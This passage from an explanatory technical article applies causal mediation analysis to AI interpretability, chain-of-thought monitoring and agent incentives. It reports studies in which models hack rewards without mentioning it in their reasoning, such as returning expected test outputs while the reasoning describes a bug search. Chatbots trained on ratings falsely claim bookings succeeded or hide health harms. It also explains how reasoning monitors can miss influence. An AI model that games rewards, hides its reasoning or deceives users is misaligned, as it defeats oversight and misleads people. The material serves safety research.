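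Pinning did not reliably improve the search for circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* judged circuits by how well they worked alone, how much their removal damaged the task, and whether the removal spared other tasks. Pinning all eligible later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the score for sparing other tasks but lowered the other two. All three tests let the remaining heads respond, so choosing heads by a more direct effect partly optimises for the wrong quantity, which may explain these results.

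### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply direct effects to much smaller units than heads and layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for a model's MLP layers that reproduces their outputs using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sport.

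For one prompt, they then build a version of the model that uses these features, add correction terms so that its output exactly matches the original, and freeze two things at their ordinary values: the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each token. With these frozen, every direct interaction between features is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

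edge weight = (activation of s) × (connection strength from s to t)

The connection strength sums the effects along all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads' copying that don't pass through another feature. An edge is thus a direct effect relative to the other features in the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that such edge weights are exact once attention is frozen. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), an edge also includes effects that pass through the base model's MLP layers, because the graphs show only how a model differs from the base model it came from.

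A feature's total influence on the answer is the sum of its contributions along every path. Suppose feature s supplies 2 of the 4 units of input that activate feature t, and t adds 3 to the answer's logit. Half of t's contribution comes from s, so this path carries 1.5. If s also contributes 0.5 through a direct edge to the logit, its total influence is 2.0. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence this way, as a signed contribution through linearised paths. Researchers also use total influence to reduce the graphs to a readable size. For instance, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the fewest features that carry 80 per cent of the total influence and the fewest edges that carry 98 per cent.

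Total influence is still not the effect of removing the feature, because a feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. If t's threshold is 3, removing s reduces t's input from 4 to 2 and switches t off, so the logit falls by 3.5 rather than 2.0. The graph also contains only features that are active on the prompt, so it can show a feature that is already lowering the answer's logit, but not a backup feature that would become active only after an ablation.

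Freezing attention leaves out any effect a feature has on where the model attends, so the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the three letters come from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing the attention patterns. They tested the graphs by suppressing groups of features and checking the effect on others, but these tests also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect an effect of this kind.

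The omission also matters for self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads in the indirect-object circuit and found that the strength of a head's response correlated with how closely the Name Movers' output aligned with its query weights, which help determine where the head attends. The response did not correlate significantly with alignment to the key or value weights. Ten heads is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the Name Movers in this circuit affect later heads largely by changing their attention, which an attribution graph holds fixed.

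## Written reasoning as a mediator between prompt and answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is a mediator between the prompt and the answer. Unlike the output of an attention head, it can be read by people, so AI companies check it for signs of planned misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. How much monitoring can reveal depends partly on how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the text.

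### Two routes to the answer

The causal graph has three variables and two routes:

```
prompt → written reasoning → answer
prompt → answer
```

The prompt can affect the answer directly because a transformer attends to the prompt, as well as to its own reasoning, while it writes the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe how a model asked to repair a faulty program can return a table of the outputs that the visible tests expect, while its reasoning recounts an ordinary search for the bug. Someone who read only the reasoning would see nothing suspicious.

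If a model can do something only by working it out in writing, it can't leave the work out of its reasoning and still succeed. If it can go directly from prompt to answer, it may or may not mention what it is doing, and a monitor has to rely on the model's habit of writing it down. That habit is often reliable enough to be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, reports that monitors do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

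### A worked example with a hint

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question, and we can add the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to the prompt. We save the reasoning the model writes with and without this hint, then have the model answer under all four combinations of prompt and reasoning. The table gives illustrative probabilities that it answers B.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
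|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With the prompt without the hint as the reference value,

- the total effect of the hint is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7,
- the natural direct effect is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1,
- the natural indirect effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5,
- the mediated interaction is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1.

The total indirect effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This is how much the probability of B would fall if the hint stayed in the prompt but the model's reasoning were what it would have written without the hint. The reasoning therefore accounts for 71 per cent of the hint's effect excluding the interaction, and 86 per cent including it.

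None of these numbers depends on whether the reasoning mentions the professor. All four probabilities could be the same whether the model writes that the professor is probably right or doesn't mention the professor and finds weak arguments for B.

An experimenter can fill in the whole table by pasting one prompt's reasoning after another prompt. But the pasted combinations can be unnatural. If the reasoning includes "as the professor suggests" and the prompt mentions no professor, the mismatch may affect the answer. Models' outputs are also usually partly random, so each entry should be an average over many samples of reasoning.

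### What the common tests estimate

Researchers use several other tests of written reasoning, and these estimate different effects.

| Test | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|
| Paste hinted reasoning after the prompt without the hint | Natural indirect effect of the hint |
| Paste unhinted reasoning after the prompt with the hint | Natural direct effect, compared with an ordinary run without the hint; total indirect effect, compared with an ordinary run with it |
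| Cut the reasoning short or replace it with "...", then force an answer | Effect of the missing reasoning on the answer |
| Corrupt a step, then let the model continue | Total effect of that step |
| Stop the answer from attending to the prompt | Loss from cutting the direct route |
| Resample a sentence and everything after it | Total effect of that sentence |

Replacing the reasoning with "..." doesn't measure an indirect effect of the prompt, because "..." is not the reasoning that the model would have written without the hint. Suppose that in the example, the prompt with the hint and no reasoning gives B a probability of 0.6. Removing the reasoning then lowers the probability of B by 0.3, only half the total indirect effect, because "..." doesn't support another answer as the unhinted reasoning does. The test can also find a large effect when the hint has none, since removing the working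 from a long calculation may make the answer wrong with or without the hint. To measure an effect of the hint using "...", we would have to use it with both prompts, which gives a controlled direct effect.

Some of the prompt's influence counts as mediated under attention masking but as direct under pasting. When a transformer writes its reasoning, it attends to the prompt and computes internal values at every token. Those values can hold information about the prompt that the words don't express. If we stop the answer from attending to the prompt, this information still reaches it through the reasoning tokens. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explicitly count this information as part of the mediated route. If we instead paste the reasoning text after a different prompt, the model recomputes the internal values, so only the words carry over. Pasting therefore measures the effect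 that is relevant to a monitor that reads only the text.

Masking has other problems as a measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent, so they expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its reasoning. But masking the reasoning from the answer changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. In another model, the measured effect of masking the prompt varied with the model's certainty about its answer. They prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt and reasoning tokens. This ranked the two models as expected, but sensitivity to tiny changes need not match the effect of removing a hint.

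### The effect of a single sentence

The same distinction applies within a chain of thought, where each sentence can affect the answer directly or by changing the sentences that follow. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The paper measured a sentence's importance in three ways.

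1. Interrupt the model just before and just after the sentence, force it to answer 100 times at each point, and compare the answers.
2. Let the model write 100 complete solutions that include the sentence and 100 from the point just before it. Compare the answers, using only the new solutions whose replacement sentence differs in meaning.
3. Stop all later tokens from attending to the sentence, and record how the model's predictions for each later sentence change.

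Forcing the model to answer without further reasoning measures a sentence's controlled direct effect. By this measure, the most important sentences were calculations. Resampling measures the total effect, which includes a sentence's influence on later reasoning. By that measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as a decision to go back and check, mattered more. A calculation can settle the answer but have a small total effect, because the model would have done the same calculation anyway after choosing its plan. A plan may barely change a forced answer, but it determines which calculations follow. Anyone asking whether a sentence about self-preservation led a model to commit blackmail in a test therefore has to say which effect they mean.

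Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression to isolate the direct effects between sentences. The wording of the sentences in between stays the same, but their internal values can change because they can't attend to the suppressed sentence either, so the effect is direct only relative to the written text. The rank correlation between the suppression and resampling measures averaged 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect routes are shorter. Bogdan and colleagues take this agreement as support for both measures, but it is too weak for one to replace the other.

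### The dispute over hint tests

Most claims that written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, come from a simple experiment. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they call the reasoning unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 to argue that written reasoning is systematically unfaithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. The rates for Qwen and DeepSeek above are much higher, so the result can vary widely with the model and the set-up.

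A hint test shows that the hint had a total effect on the answer and whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. It doesn't measure how much of the effect passed through the reasoning and how much was direct. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set out to measure this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They first repeated the hint test on three small models and three sets of questions, with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, the answer in a block of metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the pieces of reasoning that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint.

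Zaman and Srivastava then pasted reasoning between prompts, as in the worked example, and calculated the natural direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every model and every set of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The two effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the three question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect generally dominated when the metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect dominated for the subtler black squares. They conclude that reasoning which omits a hint can still carry part of its influence, so it isn't merely an explanation made up after the decision.

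They also argue that much of the omission is compression, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. To test this, they sampled each model's reasoning repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor hint was close to 90 per cent for Gemma but below 50 per cent for the other two models. For the metadata and black squares, extra samples made little difference in these models. The compression argument therefore fits the professor hint best. Even for that hint, they acknowledge that the test can't show whether a sample that doesn't mention it left out a real step or the model is only occasionally candid.

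Defenders of the hint test can accept the indirect effects and still object that knowing about them doesn't help a monitor. Suppose a model reads the hint, selects B internally, and writes a plausible argument for B that never mentions the professor. If it then answers B because of that argument, the whole effect of the hint is indirect, even though the argument leaves out the hint that prompted it. A monitor usually sees one sample, and this one would mislead it. Mediation analysis tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether the text accurately describes how the prompt affected the reasoning.

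The natural indirect effect can't by itself rule out that the hint and the argument are each enough to produce B. In that case, pasting the argument after the prompt without the hint would change the answer, even though the model, given the hint, would have answered B whatever it wrote. This is the redundant case from the first section, and a negative mediated interaction would reveal it.

Zaman and Srivastava's best reply is that the hint test does not support its users' conclusions either. A model can pass by mentioning a hint that had no influence, or fail by omitting one influence even if it describes the rest of its reasoning accurately. They describe the test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Models trained to pass it might learn to mention artificial hints without becoming more open about anything else.

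Errors in detecting mentions of the hint weaken the evidence for unmentioned influence. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time, but it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. If these figures all describe the same sample, about one in eight of the texts it classified as not mentioning the hint did mention it. They repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. This error rate is unlikely to explain indirect effects as large as the direct ones, but it makes the exact sizes uncertain.

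The pattern was also less consistent in a larger model trained to reason. For Qwen3-32B, the natural indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both sets of questions tested, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

A monitor that reads the reasoning can notice a prompt's influence on the answer only if that influence passes through the reasoning and the text describes it recognisably. Mediation analysis can detect when the first condition fails, and a hint test can detect when the second does. A high rate of unmentioned hints is therefore evidence against relying on a monitor to notice such hints, but it doesn't show that the models ignore their reasoning.

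### When the written steps matter

To test whether models depend on their written steps, Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. In Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer more often on datasets where the model was less accurate.

| Dataset | Model's ordinary accuracy | Corrupted steps that led to a wrong answer |
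|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Only the mathematics problems had altered numbers and operations, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations of dataset and error type. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, while verbal errors did so in 6.5 per cent of cases on GSM8K. Difficulty thus mattered far more than the type of error. The trend also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was weaker in a DeepSeek model trained to reason, which was generally less likely to follow the errors.

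The experiment does not establish their conclusion that a model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks and that the text therefore carries no signal for a monitor. A corrupted step can have no total effect because later steps repair the damage, as backup heads do after an ablation. Here the model kept writing after the error and could have redone the calculation in the new text. The reasoning as a whole might still carry the prompt's influence even though no single step was essential. To show that the model bypasses its reasoning, an experimenter would have to stop it from writing more after the error.

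The result for hard tasks may also be overstated, because a model that struggles with a question can answer wrongly after an interruption without adopting the particular error. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter criterion. Their models followed chains of two to six invented facts, such as "The r of X is Y", and wrote down the result of each step. For each step, they chose a false result that would lead to one specific wrong answer, and they counted a change only if the model switched to that answer.

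Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane introduced the false result in two ways. Editing the text of a step changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2 per cent of cases. Patching the step's internal values at one layer, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for patches at random positions. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points for chains of two facts and 6.6 for chains of six. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their written steps, especially on easy questions.

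However, an edit changes the words and everything the model computes from them, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the earlier layers, so it may already have influenced later tokens. Some patches also did not fit exactly because the two names had different numbers of tokens. The lower figure therefore measures the step's effect through its internal values from one layer onwards, and the higher figure is closer to the total effect of the written words. Because a monitor reads the words, the higher figure may be more relevant.

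Their results on difficulty also complicate Jia and Mu's. For Qwen3-4B, the patching rate stayed between 75 and 79 per cent at every chain length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4 per cent for two facts to 29.7 per cent for six, so the weaker model relied less on its written steps as the problems got harder. Artificial look-up questions may not behave like ordinary reasoning, but these results show that difficulty doesn't make written steps essential in every model.

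A model's ability to answer without written reasoning gives some idea of how much the prompt could influence the answer directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied this ability and models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning. Answering without reasoning improved as base models became better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. Control over the reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, and with training on model-generated text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but uses them to predict that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. More of the prompt's influence could bypass the written reasoning, and the reasoning could become less revealing.

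### Training against the direct route

Developers can try to make a model depend more on its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and answer, receives a reward, and then has its parameters updated. Jia and colleagues left the writing and the reward unchanged and altered only the update, in four alternative ways:

- hide the prompt from the answer tokens while computing the update,
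- compute everything as usual, but block the learning signal that would strengthen attention from the answer to the prompt,
- let only the reasoning tokens contribute to the parameter changes,
- disturb the model's internal representation of the prompt and train the model to cope with the disturbance.

They trained small models on arithmetic with hints that were right three quarters of the time, on program repair where cheating could pass the tests, and on mathematics without hints. On these tasks, the models' answers came to depend more on the written reasoning, and shortcuts became more visible in it. In some settings, the models also became less likely to follow wrong hints. The added visibility helps a monitor even where the model takes just as many shortcuts. After training, however, the model can still go directly from prompt to answer, so nothing forces it to keep relying on its written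 reasoning.

CASE, the method of Wang, Yao and colleagues, also blocks the direct attention route when the model is in use. It first trains the model on ordinary examples and three kinds of altered example. In one kind, the instruction stays the same but the reasoning leads to a different answer, and the model must give that answer. In another, the instruction contains a misleading cue, and the model must keep to the answer that the reasoning supports. In the third, the instruction is empty. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE improved faithfulness scores by an average of 37 per cent over the strongest competing methods, with competitive accuracy. Some of that gain is to be expected, because one of the scores tests whether the answer follows substituted reasoning, and the first kind of altered example trains the model to do this.

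Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried simply deleting the instruction before the model answers, which gave lower accuracy and lower faithfulness than masking. One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that deletion removes the information about the instruction in the reasoning tokens' internal values, which masking preserves. If so, the masked model's answers rely partly on information that isn't visible in the text. Closing the direct route by masking makes the reasoning tokens more important to the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that their wording contains everything the answer depends on.

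### A penalty on the reasoning itself

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the intended task) that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

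Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the same period, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number that it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining fast.

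The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a single pair of runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The figures don't show which route the silent hacks took. The model might have learned to hack without working out the shortcut in writing, which would strengthen the direct route. Or it might have kept planning its shortcuts in the text but in more innocent-sounding words, in which case the effect would still be indirect. Pasting the silent reasoning after a version of the task that offers no shortcut could help distinguish these explanations. If the model attempted the shortcut anyway, the text would still contain the plan, and a better monitor might learn to recognise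 it.

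## Instrumental control incentives as indirect effects

A social media recommender trained to maximize clicks might show posts that change a user's opinions, if people with the new opinions click more. The user's opinions then mediate the effect of the recommender's choice on its reward. Researchers can add an agent's choice and reward to a causal graph to work out, before training the agent, which mediators it would have an incentive to influence.

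### A causal graph with a decision in it

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents the recommender as a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with some nodes marked as an agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. The recommender's decision is which posts to show, and its utility is clicks.

```
original opinions → system's model of the opinions → posts
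original opinions → opinions after reading → clicks
posts → opinions after reading
posts → clicks
```

An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. This recommender can observe its model of the user's opinions, but not the opinions themselves.

The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal influence model adds a function for every variable except the decision. The agent supplies the missing function, called its policy, which picks a decision based on what the agent observes. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, so the total, direct and indirect effects of the decision are defined. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher average utility.

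The worked model from the first section can serve as a small recommender. Let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, let X be 1 if the user ends up with strong opinions, and let clicks be

U = 10 + 2D + 3X + 4DX

where X is 1 with probability 0.7 after political posts and 0.2 after apolitical ones. Political posts bring 16.9 clicks on average and apolitical posts 10.6, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

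### From what a variable does to what an agent would use it for

Strong opinions raise clicks in this model, but that alone doesn't tell us whether the recommender would use its posts to produce them. An older concept, value of control, covers part of the question. A variable has value of control if the agent could get more utility by also choosing that variable's function:

highest average U, choosing the policy < highest average U, choosing the policy and the function for X

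Decision theorists describe this value as the most an agent should pay a wizard to control the variable. A wizard who gave every user strong opinions would raise the recommender's clicks from 16.9 to 19, so this control is worth 2.1 clicks.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) replaced this definition because it overstated what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under it, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. The recommender would likewise gain if it could control the user's original opinions, which no post can change.

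The new definition considers only influence that the agent's decision can have. Carey and colleagues called it a control incentive, and the 2021 paper renamed it an instrumental control incentive. Let d\* be the decision that an optimal policy makes and d an alternative. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if

average of U(d\*, X(d)) ≠ average of U(d\*)

where both averages are for cases in which the agent observes the same things. On the left, X responds as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else responds to d\*. Carey and colleagues spell out that the inequality must hold for every optimal policy, in at least one situation that can occur and for at least one alternative decision.

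If the recommender still shows political posts but users hold the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones, average clicks fall from 16.9 to 13.4. By the definition, the recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

A variable can have value of control without an instrumental control incentive, as the user's original opinions do, or an incentive without value of control. For an example of the second case, suppose that D is 0 or 1, X always equals D, and U equals X. The agent chooses D = 1, which makes X = 1, so setting X directly could not increase utility. But utility would fall from 1 to 0 if X responded as though D were 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

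### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Suppose first that there is no such path. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, or no path leads from X to utility. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so X(d) = X(d\*) and replacing one with the other changes nothing. In the second case, changing X cannot change utility. The two averages are therefore equal in both cases, whatever functions the model contains.

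Now suppose there is a path from the decision through X to utility. To show that an incentive is possible, we need only one set of functions that produces it. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead responds as though the decision were 0, X and every variable after it on the path become 0, including utility.

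In the recommender's diagram, only the opinions after reading and the clicks themselves lie on a path from posts to clicks. (An optimal policy may also change variables that don't affect its utility. Those changes are side effects, and the definition finds no incentive for them.)

### The baseline is the optimal decision

Everitt and colleagues remark that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X, for every optimal policy. The reference value is the decision the optimal policy makes, though it is easy to use a passive or harmless decision by mistake.

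The first section considered the model U = DX with X = D, where D is 0 or 1. Its natural indirect effect is 0 measured from D = 0 and −1 measured from D = 1. The optimal decision is D = 1, so the relevant effect is −1, and there is an instrumental control incentive on X. An auditor who used inaction (D = 0) as the baseline would find no indirect effect and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no incentive to control X.

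The opposite error is also possible, where the natural indirect effect is nonzero but the agent has no incentive to influence X. If U is 1 when either D or X is 1, the natural indirect effect measured from inaction (D = 0) is 1, but an agent that chooses D = 1 gets full utility whatever the value of X. The table adds a third case, in which posts gain three clicks directly but lose one by tiring the user. In every row, X = D and the optimal decision is D = 1.

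| Utility | Natural indirect effect from D = 0 to 1 | Natural indirect effect from D = 1 to 0 | Incentive on X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 0 | −1 | yes |
| 1 if D or X is 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3D − X | −1 | 1 | yes |

In the last row, the incentive is to keep X low. The agent tires the user anyway because it cannot show the posts otherwise. If it could, it would gain a click. The definition requires only that the two averages differ, so it covers influence that hurts the agent's objective as well as influence that helps it, and the sign of the effect shows which is which.

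An auditor who prefers a harmless baseline can still get the right answer by calculating the total indirect effect from that baseline. As the first section showed, reversing the direction of a comparison turns a total indirect effect into a natural indirect effect with the opposite sign. In the recommender model, the total indirect effect of switching to political posts is 3.5 clicks, which matches the fall from 16.9 to 13.4, while the natural indirect effect is only 1.5.

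### A possible incentive, an actual one and a system that acts on it

An analysis of incentives can support three claims of increasing strength:

- **The graph permits an incentive.** Some set of functions that fits the diagram would produce one. Finding a path is enough to establish this.
- **The model has an incentive.** The functions that actually connect the variables produce one. Establishing this requires those functions, or at least estimates of the effects.
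- **The trained system acts on the incentive.** Its behaviour depends on what it can gain through the variable. Establishing this requires experiments on the system.

In the model where either D or X is enough, the graph contains the path, so an incentive is possible, but the functions produce none. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can indicate an incentive that does not exist. They expect such cases to be rare because, by a known theorem about causal graphs, almost all probability distributions have whatever dependence the graph allows, and they think this result would carry over to incentives. Redundancy is common in engineered systems, however, so the exceptions may matter more in practice than the theorem suggests.

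If the diagram is correct and contains no path, no choice of functions can produce an incentive, so designers can rule one out without measuring anything. This is why researchers redesign objectives to remove paths.

Even an actual incentive doesn't determine what a trained system will do, because training may stop before it reaches an optimal policy, or may never include the behaviour that would exploit the variable.

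### Incentive and intention

The definition of an incentive refers to optimal policies, but people who worry about manipulation often want to know why a particular system acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for this purpose. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

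For a single variable X, and with d\* now standing for the decision the agent actually makes, their main condition is

average of U(d, X(d\*)) ≥ average of U(d\*)

for some alternative d. The left side minus the right is the natural direct effect of switching from d\* to d. Intention therefore depends on a direct effect where the incentive depends on an indirect one. If switching would cost the agent utility overall but its direct effect is zero or positive, the whole loss must come through X, which makes X a sufficient reason for the decision. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes would do, which keeps irrelevant side effects out.

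An agent can have an incentive on X without intending the value that X takes. In the model where posts tire the user, withholding the posts would still not be as good as showing them if the user were guaranteed to be tired anyway, so the recommender doesn't intend to tire anyone. The answer is less obvious in the model U = DX. If X is guaranteed to be 1, choosing D = 0 still gives U = 0, so X alone is not a sufficient reason for choosing D = 1. Ward and colleagues allow for several reasons that are sufficient only together, as when someone gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction. But X then counts as intended only if the model includes another variable on the direct path from D to U, so that both variables can be guaranteed together. Whether X is intended, like whether an effect is direct, can therefore depend on which steps the modeller includes.

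An agent can also intend an outcome that it has no incentive to cause. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama and gets a reward of 1 if the user watches. The user watches anything that matches the preference, and also anything addictive, so always matching the preference and always showing addictive content are both optimal. If we add a variable for whether the user is hooked, there is no instrumental control incentive on it, because matching preferences earns the same reward without hooking anyone. But if training produces the addictive policy, the recommender intends to hook users who prefer comedy, relative to a policy of always showing drama. Finding no incentive therefore shows that the system can get the best score without manipulation, but not that it won't manipulate.

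Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical criterion applies to both concepts despite these differences. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to the agent's utility.

They also propose guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour, a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. They apply it to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained on levels with the coin in different places did change course.

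The test is harder to interpret for language models because adding a guarantee to a prompt can also change other things. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to the text's subject, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

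### What a diagram can miss

The path criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A diagram looks the same whether influence over opinions is worth 3.5 clicks or a thousandth of a click. The criterion also assumes that the designers have drawn the diagram correctly, and mistakes in it can hide an incentive.

If the diagram includes opinions but omits the arrow from posts to opinions, the criterion wrongly rules out an incentive to control opinions. If the diagram leaves opinions out, the effect through opinions becomes part of the direct arrow from posts to clicks. The recommender would behave as before, but the diagram would have no variable for opinions, so the criterion could not identify this incentive.

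Recording how the system behaves won't always reveal the mistake. If X always copies D, a model in which U copies X produces the same data under every policy as a model in which U copies D directly, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change X without changing D.

The older definition is still useful here because an agent would exploit a variable that has value of control but no path from the decision if it found a way to influence it that the designers had missed. The 2019 paper gives the example of the Super Mario environment, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent could use this to rewrite its own score.

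The theory also assumes a perfectly rational agent, which no trained system is. Everitt and colleagues defended this assumption in 2019 by arguing that systems approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. Their results cover a single decision, though choosing a policy for a long series of actions can count as one decision.

### Systems trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. One of their tests closely matches the path from decision through mediator to utility. In it, a user who is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, asks the chatbot for advice, decides, and then continues the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience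 in the simulation and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned not to mention the harms, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but another of their tests does not rely on the same assumption about harmful actions. A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, the booking tool fails, and users tend to give bad ratings when told about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking.

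In the remaining two tests, users already held a political view or wanted to do something harmful, and rated the chatbot highly for supporting them. This flattery works without changing the user's opinion, so the reply's effect on the rating is direct relative to that opinion. The results therefore show that the chatbot exploited users' opinions, but not that it had an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave appropriately with the rest.

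The chatbot's written reasoning sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate users, usually for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues decline to infer intent from this, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply. Ward and colleagues' test would be more informative, because it checks whether the chatbot still gives the same advice when what the user will do is fixed.

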